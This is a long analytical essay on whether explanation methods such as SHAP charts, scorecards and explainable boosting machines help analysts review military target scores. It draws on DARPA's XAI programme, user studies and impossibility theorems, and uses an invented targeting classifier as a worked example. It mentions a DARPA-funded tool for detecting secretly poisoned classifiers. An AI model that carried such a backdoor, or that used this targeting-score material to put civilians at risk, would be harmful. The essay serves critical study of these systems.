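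A scorecard gives points for a few facts and adds them up. Doctors have written hundreds of scorecards by hand, but a program called RiskSLIM chooses the facts and the whole-number points from data. Rudin shows its five-item card for predicting an arrest within three years of release. Two items concern the number of earlier arrests and one concerns arrests under local ordinances, and each adds a point. Being 18 to 24 at release also adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 0 means a 27 percent risk, 1 means 50 percent and 4 means 95 percent.

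Explainable boosting machines, which Microsoft Research developed, can take in much more. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes their predictions as a simple sum of feature contributions. Written out, with named pairs included, the sum is

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is the starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve that turns one feature into points, for example 0 points for one handset a year, 12 for three and 15 for six or more. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid that does the same for a pair of features. During training, the program cycles through the features many times, making a small correction to one curve at a time. It then picks the pairs that remove most of the remaining error. A chart for one person lists the points from each curve and grid. The chart is faithful because the model only adds up those points.

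But a boosting machine with 37 features has 37 curves, not counting those for pairs of features. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle about seven items at once. A reviewer could check any one curve and still not understand the model as a whole.

### The example as a rule

The invented classifier is already a scorecard if its terms appear as they stand in the formula:

| Item | Points |
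|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 |
| Contact with a listed person | 20 |
| Frequent presence near a flagged site | 10 |
| Contact with a listed person **and** frequent change of handset | 40 |
| **Put forward if the total is above** | **50** |

The fourth line shows that handset changes count only for people who have contact with a listed person, which no single bar in the SHAP chart shows. A reviewer who finds that the handset record is wrong can strike out that line and get the correct score.

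A rule list is even shorter. Only two of the eight possible combinations score above 50: contact with handset changes (70), and all three features (80). The list therefore needs only one rule, which puts a person forward if he has contact with a listed person and often changes his handset. Presence near the flagged site makes no difference at this threshold. Its 10-point bar is a correct share of the score, but nothing a reviewer found in the location data could take the man off the list. If a commander lowered the threshold to 35, the site would matter, because contact and the site together score 40.

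A boosting machine trained to imitate this classifier might not show the rule so plainly, because it fits the single features first and they take up as much of the joint effect as they can. If all eight combinations were equally common, the machine would start at 0 and give 40 points for contact, 20 for handsets and 10 for the site. Its grid for contact and handsets would add 10 points for a person with both or neither, and subtract 10 for a person with only one. Someone who changes handsets but has no contact would get 20 − 10 = 10, the same as someone with none of the features. Every total would be right, but the reader would have to add the terms to see that handset changes count for nothing by themselves. Engineers can rearrange the terms without altering any score, so they would have to choose which version reviewers see.

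### What a readable score costs in accuracy

If readable models put many more civilians on the list, few people would want them, however clear they were. When DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme, it assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and illustrated it with a figure that, as Rudin pointed out, was not based on data. She calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a natural meaning. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Her team improved its predictions much more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then fixing those faults. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation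 did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

She also suggests why this might happen so often. Quite different models may predict almost equally well on a finite dataset, and if there are many of them, some are probably simple. She presents this as a theory that still needs support. Even where a simple model exists, it may be hard to find.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly support her view, especially those that include boosting machines. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on 442,067 responses to an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. The boosting machine had a 0.843 chance of ranking a random person who had had one above a random person who hadn't, and all ten models fell between 0.8395 and 0.844. Only about 6 percent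 of respondents had had a heart attack, and on a measure better suited to rare cases the boosting machine scored 0.263, against 0.266 for the best opaque model.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two of the survey's features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, are often consequences of the condition the models were supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the spread between the models. If an army's target score still favors people with more intelligence on file, that is a bigger problem than whether the model is readable or opaque.

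This was one task, whereas *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) covers 40 datasets. The boosting machine averaged 0.9188 on them, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular opaque tree models, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The small lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets. Without them, all three models average about 0.908 or 0.909. The researchers also designed two readable models that are more compact, and these scored between 0.6 and 1.4 points lower than the leaders. On this evidence, a model that people can read one piece at a time loses little or no predictive performance, and one they can take in whole loses a modest amount.

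*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. The boosting machine did slightly better in the 79 classification tasks, but the ranking was not stable. A dataset's properties did not reliably predict which method would do best, so an army would have to try several on its own records. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

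In some tests, readable models did worse than opaque ones. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new neural network beat the readable models on nearly every dataset and matched or slightly trailed XGBoost, which implies that the readable models trailed XGBoost too. Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons published alongside a new model can unintentionally favour it. That warning also applies to *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), which presents a new neural network that keeps the effect of each feature visible and reports that it did about as well as its opaque counterpart.

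No army has published a comparison like these for surveillance records. Small gaps could matter there, since an extra tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate would put another 1,000 of every million civilians on the list. But a gap that small would be hard to measure, because a hand-check of 400 people, about the size of the one +972 Magazine's sources described, has a margin of error of around three percentage points.

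Rudin proposed that for certain high-stakes decisions the law should forbid a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A defence ministry could impose the weaker rule on its contractors without publishing anything.

### When the inputs are opaque

The scorecard starts from "contact with a listed person", but a person or program first has to decide that there was contact. One program may have matched a voice on a recording, another may have recognised a face, and a third may have inferred a relationship from a pattern of calls, which analysts call link analysis. Each of these programs is a classifier with its own errors, and often a neural network. The scorecard is then readable, but the classifiers that supply its inputs are as opaque as before.

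Suppose the contact feature is the confidence, c, of a voice-matching program instead of 0 or 1. For a man with the other two features, the score is 10 + 20c + 10 + 40c = 20 + 60c, which passes 50 as soon as c is above 0.5. A voice match only slightly more likely than not to be right would put him forward. The readable formula lets an engineer discover this in a minute, which is an advantage, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the voice was his.

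In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military decision-support software commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel points out that the number of calls between two phones is a measurement. Concluding that the callers belong to the same organisation requires assumptions, such as that nobody else uses those phones. He adds that combining sources, each with its own inaccuracies, can increase the total uncertainty. A contribution chart that only divides the score among features doesn't show these assumptions or inaccuracies.

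Rudin would respond by making the lower layers readable as well. She describes neural networks for images that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat look like those of known clay-coloured sparrows. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. She admits it is much harder to define readability for images than for tables, and her examples do not include voice recordings or networks of calls.

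Combined intelligence may also need a complicated model. The ICRC describes older rule-based systems as more predictable and understandable than machine learning, but less useful for complex assessments with unknown variables. That comparison does not refute Rudin, because it concerns handwritten rules, while CORELS and boosting machines learn theirs from data. The more serious difficulty is that her claim depends on meaningful columns. If the machine finds its own features, as Yossi Sariel expected, the result could be a short sum of quantities that nobody can name.

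Her answer to the worry that people will game a readable score is also weaker in war. She argues that a good score is hard to cheat, since someone who improves his credit score should become a better borrower by doing so. But a fighter who learns of the handset rule can keep one phone and remain a fighter. The army would have to show the rule only to its reviewers, which would limit how many outsiders could check it.

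### Readable and still wrong

People have written bad scorecards for a century. Rudin mentions one from 1928 that anyone could read. The criminologist Ernest Burgess wrote it to predict parole violations, and it gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". She thinks faults like these are easier to find and argue about when people can read the scorecard, which is true if somebody is looking for them and has the authority to change it.

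In the heart-attack study, the readable boosting machine was no fairer than the opaque XGBoost model. With a single threshold, it caught 89 percent of the men's heart attacks but only 75 percent of the women's, and XGBoost had practically the same gap. But Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see which pairs of features in the boosting machine involved sex, and they cut the gap to about one percentage point by editing those terms and the starting values. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well for both models.

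The one-line rule in the example is easy to read, but if used for targeting it would still flag the civil defence worker with a listed cousin and several lost phones. Holland Michel recalls SKYNET, an American program that gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda, higher than that of many actual members, because of his movements and phone use. With a readable score, an analyst could have seen that it rested on travel and calls, and a reporter has ordinary reasons for both. But the score would have ranked him just as high, and an analyst in a hurry might have found the stated reasons convincing.

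### Reading the reports instead

Some writers on military law care more about the evidence behind a score than about the model's reasons. They argue that the reviewer has to make his own judgement about the man, so he needs the recording, the photograph or the informant's report more than an explanation of the classifier. The ICRC comes close to this position. It holds that humans must make the legal determinations, that they need to scrutinise the available information independently, and that they should be able to check an output against another source. But it also wants users to understand and challenge what the software produces, so it does not treat the evidence as a substitute for reasons.

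A transcript might show that the man phoned a listed person about a burst water pipe, which neither a chart nor a scorecard would show. The call would still count as "contact with a listed person", and his score would still be 80.

The main objection is that review would take too long. If reviewers spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, 50 analysts working eight hours a day would need about three months. Armies want this kind of software largely because it is fast, and Holland Michel cites estimates that it could reduce hours of work to minutes. The ICRC holds that commanders must preserve enough time for deliberation, which in practice may mean attacking fewer people.

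A readable rule would leave the reviewer less to read, because he would know which reports to open. In the example, he needs evidence of the contact and of the handset changes, and if either is false the man comes off the list. The evidence has to come from a source other than the phone-data feed. If another person was carrying the man's phones, checking both facts against that feed would not reveal the mistake.

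## Third view: judge an explanation by how analysts perform with it

Supporters of the third view would test an explanation by giving analysts the same cases with and without it and counting their mistakes. If a crude chart prevented more mistakes than a mathematically sound one, they would choose the crude chart.

DARPA has tested this idea more fully than anyone else, in a four-year explainable AI programme that began in May 2017. David Gunning created the programme, and David Aha worked on its evaluation at the US Naval Research Laboratory. Gunning and Aha argued in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that researchers have to judge an explanation by how much it helps its users, which takes experiments with people, though they acknowledged that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient.

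### Recommendations without reasons

Gunning and Aha took their main problem from intelligence work. Algorithms search large datasets and give recommendations to analysts, who decide which to report as evidence and which to investigate further. Many of the recommendations are false alarms. The algorithms also get worse as new data stop resembling the data they learned from, which engineers call concept drift. A target-score classifier trained on peacetime phone records would probably get worse in this way once war made people flee their homes and share handsets.

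Gunning's (2016) briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six things a user should be able to find out: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. The SHAP chart for the man who scores 80 deals with the first. It gives no error rate for people like him, and a reviewer who subtracts a bar to correct for a wrong handset record gets the wrong score.

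Gunning also set a second problem, for people who direct drones and other autonomous machines and must decide which missions to give them.

### Three strategies and eleven teams

DARPA sorted the possible solutions into three strategies. In deep explanation, engineers change a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or train a second network to explain the first. Interpretable models, which Rudin recommends, have a structure people can follow from the start. In model induction, engineers experiment on a finished model from outside to infer an approximate explanation, and DARPA's example was LIME. DARPA was therefore funding the remedies of both earlier views.

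One result from DARPA's programme suggests that explanation techniques can improve accuracy, although DARPA had assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A method from Berkeley called guided zoom compares the evidence a network used for a decision with the evidence it used in training, and can correct the decision if the two don't match. Turek, who had taken over the programme two years earlier, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that guided zoom had raised one network's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on pictures of birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on pictures of aircraft.

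DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Gunning had told bidders to expect between $800,000 and $2 million a year for each development team.

Eight of the eleven teams worked on data analytics, the part of the programme closest to target scores, and they tried very different kinds of explanation. Raytheon BBN's system answers questions about pictures. Its engineers matched individual neurons to things people can name, so the system can give two wheels and handlebars as its reason for calling an object a bicycle. It also draws Grad-CAM heat maps, retrieves similar cases from its training data and gives reasons against the other possible answers. SRI International's system picks out the evidence for its answers to questions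 about photographs and films. Texas A&M University fitted surrogate models to neural networks that sort news and social media posts. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts in a pedestrian detector to see what changed.

Researchers at Rutgers University explained a program's decisions by example. Gunning's progress report *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) describes how the program would label a face as angry and then show the user some training faces that resemble it and some that don't. The researchers later tried the method with GE Healthcare on chest images that might show a collapsed lung. Turek reported that radiologists who saw the examples could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. A reviewer who uses a contribution chart might likewise learn to predict target scores very well without getting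 any better at telling fighters from other people.

In 2016 Gunning asked for structured data as well as images and video, and for problems in which the explanation would not be obvious from the video alone. The teams mostly chose pictures and text. The first test problems in Gunning and Aha's list include questions about photographs and films, street-camera footage, cooking videos, laboratory videos, and material from Twitter, Facebook and news sites. None of them involves scoring people for likeness to known members of an armed group, which limits how far the results apply to target scores. A reviewer can watch a video to check whether it shows a man cutting an orange, but cannot tell from a row of phone records whether a man is a fighter.

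### How an explanation is supposed to help

The IHMC team reviewed research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and computer science, and drew up a model of how an explanation could help someone. In this model, a user receives a recommendation with an explanation, and the explanation improves his mental model, meaning his idea of how the system works and where it fails. With a better mental model, he does the task better. He also learns when the system deserves trust, even if he began by trusting it completely or not at all, so he relies on it in the right cases.

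Any of these steps can fail, so the researchers proposed a measure for each. The table's last column applies these measures to a reviewer of target scores.

| Measure | What researchers check | Reviewer of target scores |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria chosen in advance | Do the bars add up, and does the chart name its reference? |
| Satisfaction | Whether users rate it as clear, complete and useful | Does he like the chart? |
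| Mental model | Whether users can predict what the system will do in new cases | Can he predict the score of a man who often changes handsets but has no listed contact? |
| Task performance | Whether users do their job better | Does he reject more of the people who are on the list by mistake? |
| Trust and reliance | Whether users know when to rely on the system | Does he look harder when the score rests on a single phone-data feed? |

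The same chart can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the worked example, the man in the third row scores 10, because handset changes count only for people with a listed contact. A reviewer who had seen only the SHAP chart, with its 20-point bar for handsets, would probably guess 30 and misunderstand the classifier, even if he liked the chart very much.

In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, the IHMC team (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) also urged AI researchers to describe their experiments as fully as psychologists do, including the participants, instructions and control conditions. They wanted researchers to measure how well the person and the machine perform together and separately. The 90 percent accuracy that +972 Magazine's sources reported for Lavender describes only the machine's selections, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers caught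 or added.

Gunning and Aha planned four conditions for the experiments. For target scores, four groups of analysts would review the same people. The first would see the explainable system's score with its chart, and the second would see the same score without the chart, so any difference in their performance would be the effect of the chart. The third would see only part of the chart, perhaps the three longest bars, to show which parts matter. The fourth would use the best available opaque classifier. Without the fourth group, researchers might credit a chart with improving decisions when analysts would have done even better with a more accurate score and no chart.

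### The cooking-video study

In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) studied whether an explanation still helps if it misrepresents the model. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas built a system that answers questions about cooking videos, and researchers there and at the University of Florida tested it on members of the public. The researchers were testing their own project's system, with funding from DARPA's explainable AI programme, but they reported several unfavourable results.

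The system uses a neural network to label each frame of a video with the actions, objects and places it recognises, from a set of 28 labels. A second model, which is easier to follow, represents how these labels change from frame to frame. To answer a question such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate, it searches for the stretches of video most likely to show that action, object and place together.

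The explanation has three parts. Marks under the video's progress bar show the relevant stretches, and clicking a mark jumps to that moment. Bars show a score between 0 and 1 for the action, the object and the place. A list gives the three most likely combinations. The bars resemble a contribution chart, and Nourani and colleagues describe them as the contribution of each label, but they are probabilities and do not add to a total.

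The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and assigned 40 to each of four groups. After quality checks, 156 remained.

| Group | System's answer | Explanation | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Hidden | None | 38 |
| Answer only | Shown | None | 40 |
| Accurate explanation | Shown | The model's own | 38 |
| Inaccurate explanation | Shown | From a different question | 40 |

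Everyone could watch the videos. Each person answered 20 yes-or-no questions about four videos and saw the correct answer after each question. The researchers chose the questions so that the system was right on 16 of the 20, and the three groups that saw the system's answers all saw the same answers.

People who saw the system's answers without an explanation were not significantly faster or more accurate than people who had only the video. People with accurate explanations made fewer errors than every other group and were faster than both groups without explanations. People with inaccurate explanations made more errors than any other group, including those with no AI, and worked faster than people who saw only the answers.

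The people with inaccurate explanations agreed with the system less often than either of the other groups that saw its answers, so automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it, does not seem to explain how they performed. Nourani and colleagues think the poor explanations made these people distrust a system that was usually right, so they quickly rejected correct answers. The researchers also allow that people may have lost interest and rushed.

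This is good evidence that an explanation can do harm even when the system's answers stay the same, but weaker evidence about the kind of harm to expect from a target-score chart. If an explanation borrowed from another question points to someone washing a carrot when the question was about an orange, people can see that it is wrong. But an unfaithful contribution chart can look sensible, so analysts might trust the score more than they should.

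The benefit of the accurate explanations is also hard to interpret. The marks under the progress bar took people straight to the moment they needed to watch, so people may have done better because they found the evidence sooner, whether or not they understood the model's reasons. A group that saw the bars but not the marks could have tested this. The study had no such group, though Gunning and Aha's partial-explanation condition would have provided one. If most of the benefit came from the marks, a reviewer might gain more from a link to the intercepted call than from a bar labelled "contact with a listed person".

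After the first task, everyone except the group without AI predicted the system's answers to 20 new questions. Explanations made no significant difference to these predictions or to people's estimates of the system's accuracy. The accurate explanations therefore helped people decide individual cases but did not noticeably improve their mental model of the system. Nourani and colleagues suspect the session was too short, because people saw the system fail only four times. A reviewer of target scores might see many more failures but would rarely learn that the scores were wrong.

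The study also counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable for cooking videos. But an army may miss a fighter if a reviewer wrongly rejects a target score, and may kill a civilian if he wrongly accepts one. An army testing a chart would have to count these errors separately, because a chart could reduce total errors and still leave more civilians on the list.

### Tests with game-playing AI

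Other teams tested explanations on computer games, where researchers know exactly what the AI did and people can learn the task quickly. In *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University describe an experiment with 124 people and a simple game in which an AI-controlled tank chooses which of four areas to attack. One group saw saliency maps of what the AI was attending to, another saw bars that split the AI's predicted reward for each move into types, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

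The participants worked through 14 decisions, predicting each move before they saw it, and at the end wrote down how they thought the AI worked. Only participants who had both explanations wrote significantly better accounts than those who had none. Participants predicted the next move better with the bars than with the maps, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next, and nobody clearly improved with practice.

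The researchers concluded that people needed a procedure for using the explanations, and adapted one from the US Army. Since the 1970s, soldiers have held after-action reviews to discuss what should have happened, what did happen and why. In the AI version, people predict the AI's decision, watch what it does, read the explanation and write down what they learned, then draw general conclusions at the end. In a later study with a more complex game, everyone had the same explanations, but only some people had the procedure. Those who did found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

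Doing something similar for target scores would take little software work but a lot of time. Reviewers could write down their own judgement of a person before seeing the score or the chart, then explain any difference. An officer with 20 seconds for each person could not do this.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) at Charles River Analytics report in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that people who received explanations of an AI teammate in the strategy game *StarCraft II* understood its strengths and weaknesses better and got better results with it. Getting people to accept the explanations was harder. Some participants understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail in that way. An intelligence analyst might likewise reject the man's handset bar.

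### What the programme dropped

The programme dropped two important parts of its 2016 plan. Gunning had wanted the evaluator to design common test problems during the first phase, and all the developers to demonstrate their systems on them in the second. He hoped some of these problems might grow into an open international competition. The programme's leaders later decided they would learn more from a variety of approaches in different fields, so the teams kept their own problems.

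Each team chose its own task, data and participants, which let the teams explore more widely but made their results hard to compare. A success with cooking videos cannot be ranked against a success in a strategy game. If the teams had worked on a common problem, the evaluators could have given the same cases to people with a LIME chart, people with a readable model and people with a heat map, and counted the errors in each group. Without that comparison, the programme could not settle the dispute between the first two views.

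Gunning had also asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how good and effective an explanation would be. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead, such as its account of how an explanation changes a user's mental model. These helped researchers decide what to measure, but they don't predict whether a particular chart will help a particular analyst, so designers still have to test new charts on people.

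A Naval Research Laboratory team led by Eric Vorm developed a scoring system for user studies to replace the common problems. Evaluators grade each study's design, including its task, users, explanations, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A well-designed study can get a high grade even if it finds that an explanation is useless. A defence ministry could use a system like this to check a contractor's claim that its charts improve decisions.

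### Lessons from 12,700 participants

By July 2021 the teams had tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Samples this large make it easier to detect small effects. But online workers judging pictures and games can only partly stand in for intelligence analysts, who have training, superiors and quotas.

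Turek listed the main lessons of the user studies without giving figures, and cited an evaluation report from May 2019, two years before the programme ended. One was that people preferred AI systems that explained their decisions to those that only gave decisions. That preference alone is a poor reason to buy a chart, since a reviewer may like a chart that makes him overconfident.

Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The benefit when the AI was wrong is the most encouraging finding for target scores, because a reviewer's main job is to catch the machine's errors. But people can use an explanation to catch an error only if they can recognise something wrong in it. In the huskies-and-wolves experiment, the students could see that snow is not part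 of a wolf, whereas a long bar for contact with a listed person gives a reviewer no such obvious sign of error.

Turek also warned that the effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse. Designers therefore have to weigh each addition to a chart, including bars for pairs of features, against the effort of reading it. A reviewer who reads dozens of bars may make worse decisions than one who reads three. The measures could also change over time, so an army that tested a chart on analysts in their first week would need to retest them after several months.

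The last lesson concerned systems that take advice. Berkeley researchers let people give a self-driving car written rules, which improved its safety and increased users' trust in it more than explanations alone did. Similarly, a reviewer could mark the handset record as wrong and the target-score system could recalculate the score, so the reviewer wouldn't have to subtract bars on the chart. This would work with any classifier, however opaque, as long as the reviewer could change its inputs.

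### The toolkit and its later use

The teams left a public collection of software and research called the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK). Kitware, a software company that had been part of the Berkeley team, built the first version in a one-year follow-on project. It then took the toolkit into the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that develops software for testing AI models. In November 2024 Kitware announced a further $2.2 million contract to continue the work (Kitware 2024).

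The toolkit now covers a much narrower field than the original programme. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* says it provides saliency maps, mainly for computer vision tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. *Xaitk-Saliency* includes comparing object detectors among its example uses, and xaitk-saliency's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists data scientists, researchers and software engineers as the intended users. An engineer can use such maps to discover before deployment that a detector relies on the road under a vehicle, but the software makes no charts for scores computed from phone records.

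Turek described a tool that Carnegie Mellon University developed in the programme to find poisoned classifiers, which someone has secretly trained to give wrong answers whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone. As with the mislabelled operating rooms and the classifier that learned to detect snow, explanations helped people find faults in a model, which is a different task from deciding about one person.

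It is unclear how far defence programmes in 2025 and 2026 have applied this research beyond model testing. Kitware's *AI Test, Evaluation, and Assurance* presents the toolkit as a way to explore and monitor deep learning systems for the Pentagon, alongside a newer tool for generative AI that is still in development. An undated summary, Penn State's *Middleware for Interactive XAI with Tree-based AI Performance Evaluation*, describes a first-phase US Army project that builds on the DARPA work and would help people evaluate AI agents in particular environments. Neither describes software for the analyst in DARPA's original problem, who must decide whether to believe a single recommendation.

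## Does the chart match the model?

The three views differ first on whether a contribution chart accurately represents the classifier. Defenders of SHAP can point out that its bars add up exactly to the score, but critics can reply that a reviewer who does sensible arithmetic with those bars can still get the wrong result.

### A 20-point bar worth 40 points

In the worked example, the handset report is wrong, and its bar is 20 points. A reviewer who corrects for this by subtracting the 20 points gets a score of 60 and leaves the man on the list. If the classifier rescored him with the report corrected, he would get 40 and come off the list.

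The program computed the bar correctly, but the bar includes only half of the 40 joint points. SHAP put the other half into the bar for contact, where a reviewer thinking about handsets has no reason to look.

The table shows every correction the reviewer might have to make.

| Reports found to be wrong | Score after subtracting the bars | Score from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 70 | 70 |
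| **Handsets** | **60** | **40** |
| Contact | 40 | 20 |
| Handsets and site | 50 | 30 |
| Contact and site | 30 | 10 |
| Contact and handsets | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

Subtraction gives the correct score in three of the seven rows. In the other four, the result is 20 points too high because the reviewer has removed one of two interacting features and kept the other. The error puts the man on the wrong side of the threshold only in the handset row, but that case still matters because people often share and replace phones in a war.

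The error can also go in the opposite direction. Suppose a different classifier starts at 10 and adds 60 points if either an informant or a phone record links a man to a listed person. Both do, so he scores 70, and SHAP gives each source 30 points. If the informant turns out to be unreliable, subtracting the informant's 30 points gives 40, which is below the threshold. The classifier would still give 70, because the phone record alone is enough to add the 60 points.

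The SHAP chart is a sound account of how the man's score got from 10 to 80, provided the reader accepts an equal split of joint effects. It does not show what would change the score. To find that out, the software has to run the classifier again on the corrected record.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Interactions are only one reason a chart may not match the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a family of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to do better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves.

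Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the bars add up to the score's difference from the reference. It is linear if, when a score is the sum of separate parts, its chart is the sum of the charts for those parts. Defenders count both properties as strengths. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of models, meaning roughly that a model can bend one way near the person in question and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

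A classifier with one feature, the number of handsets a person used this year, illustrates the argument. Equal numbers of people used one, two, three, four and five handsets. Here are the scores from two possible classifiers.

| Handsets this year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Second classifier | 5 | 80 | 60 | 35 | 20 | 40 |

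A man with three handsets scores 60 under both classifiers. With the average resident as the reference, any complete method must give him a bar of 60 − 40 = 20 points under either one. Now suppose that one of the handsets was his brother's. With the correct count of two, his score falls to 20 under the first classifier and rises to 80 under the second. The reviewer cannot tell from the bar whether the correction will help or hurt him. Linearity extends the problem to classifiers with many features. If the score is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature's bar depends only on its own curve, and the bar can fail to show that curve's local shape in the same way.

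A reviewer might use a chart to answer a yes-or-no question about the model near one person, such as whether a slightly lower input value would lower the score. If the attribution method is complete and linear, no way of reading the chart is guaranteed to beat a coin toss for every model in a rich class. To beat a coin toss, the reviewer's rates of correct answers when the truth is yes and when it is no must add up to more than 1.

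Sarpong and Commey cite this work as proof that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties. That is looser than the theorem, which assumes that SHAP has its properties and shows that they don't help with this kind of question.

Despite the theorem, the bars still add up, and if the model is a plain weighted sum, a reader can work back from a bar to the effect of a change because the slope is the same everywhere. The proofs assume features that can take many values, so they don't apply to the worked example, where every feature is 0 or 1 and the difficulty comes entirely from the interaction. They don't cover plain gradients or LIME either, since neither is complete, but that is not a reason to prefer those methods. The theorem proves only that a method *can* fail, and doesn't estimate how often SHAP misleads people about classifiers trained on real records.

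In trained models, SHAP and LIME can give the same feature contributions of opposite sign. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would travel by air or by land and sea. They compared SHAP and LIME on one air shipment of rapid test kits to Nigeria. For most of the models, SHAP gave the quantity shipped a positive contribution, towards air, while LIME gave it a negative one. Both can be right, because this quantity raised the prediction compared with the background shipments, while a somewhat larger quantity would have lowered it. Somebody who saw only the SHAP bar and assumed that increasing the quantity would push the prediction further towards air would have been wrong.

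Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. A reviewer who doubts a handset count of three can enter two and see whether the score changes. This takes one run of the model, while producing the SHAP values for one shipment in the freight study took 10,000.

The theorems also give some support to Rudin's preference for readable models. An explainable boosting machine could show the reviewer its whole handset curve with the man's position marked, so the reviewer could see whether the curve rises or falls near it.

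### A long bar for a feature that plays no part

Huang and Marques-Silva, who work on logical methods for explaining classifiers, argue that SHAP can give its longest bar to a feature that is irrelevant to the result.

They define "nothing to do with" precisely. A group of features is sufficient for the classifier's decision about a person if, with those features fixed at the person's actual values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. The group is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient group, and irrelevant otherwise.

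The man who scores 80 is put forward. The only minimal sufficient group for that decision is contact and handsets, so presence near the flagged site is irrelevant to it. The site's 10-point bar is not in itself an error, because the chart divides the score rather than the decision. A programmer could apply SHAP to the decision instead, with 1 for "put forward" and 0 for "not put forward". Contact and handsets would then get half a point each, and the site would get nothing.

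Dividing the decision doesn't always help. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give a classifier with four yes-or-no features. Its output is 1 if feature 4 is present along with exactly two of the other three, and 0 otherwise. When all four are present, the output is 0. Removing feature 4 leaves it at 0, because three of the other features are present instead of two. Removing any one of those three changes it to 1. So features 1, 2 and 3 settle the result here, and feature 4 is irrelevant.

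SHAP gives feature 4 a contribution of 0.17 and each of the others −0.12, so the irrelevant feature has the longest bar. This again happens because SHAP averages over the orders in which features are added. If nothing else is known about the case, learning that feature 4 is present doubles the chance of an output of 1, from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8. SHAP counts that gain even though the other three features cancel it. These figures treat all combinations of features as equally common, which they would not be in real phone records, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption. With a single reference case that has none of the features, as in the worked example, the gap widens, with feature 4 getting 0.25 and each of the others −0.08.

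The first paper in the series, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), also lists features that matter to a prediction but get a contribution of exactly zero, sometimes in the same chart as an irrelevant feature with a visible bar. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) repeats the argument with a small decision tree. Changing any one of three features would flip the tree's prediction, but the fourth feature gets the largest contribution even though changing it would not flip the prediction.

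The researchers found their early examples by having a computer search through small classifiers, which left open whether the faults were rare exceptions. Huang and Marques-Silva then proved that classifiers with these faults exist for any number of features beyond two or three, and they are confident that there are a great many. The proof does not show how common the faults are among classifiers that learn from data, and few datasets would produce a rule like "exactly two out of three".

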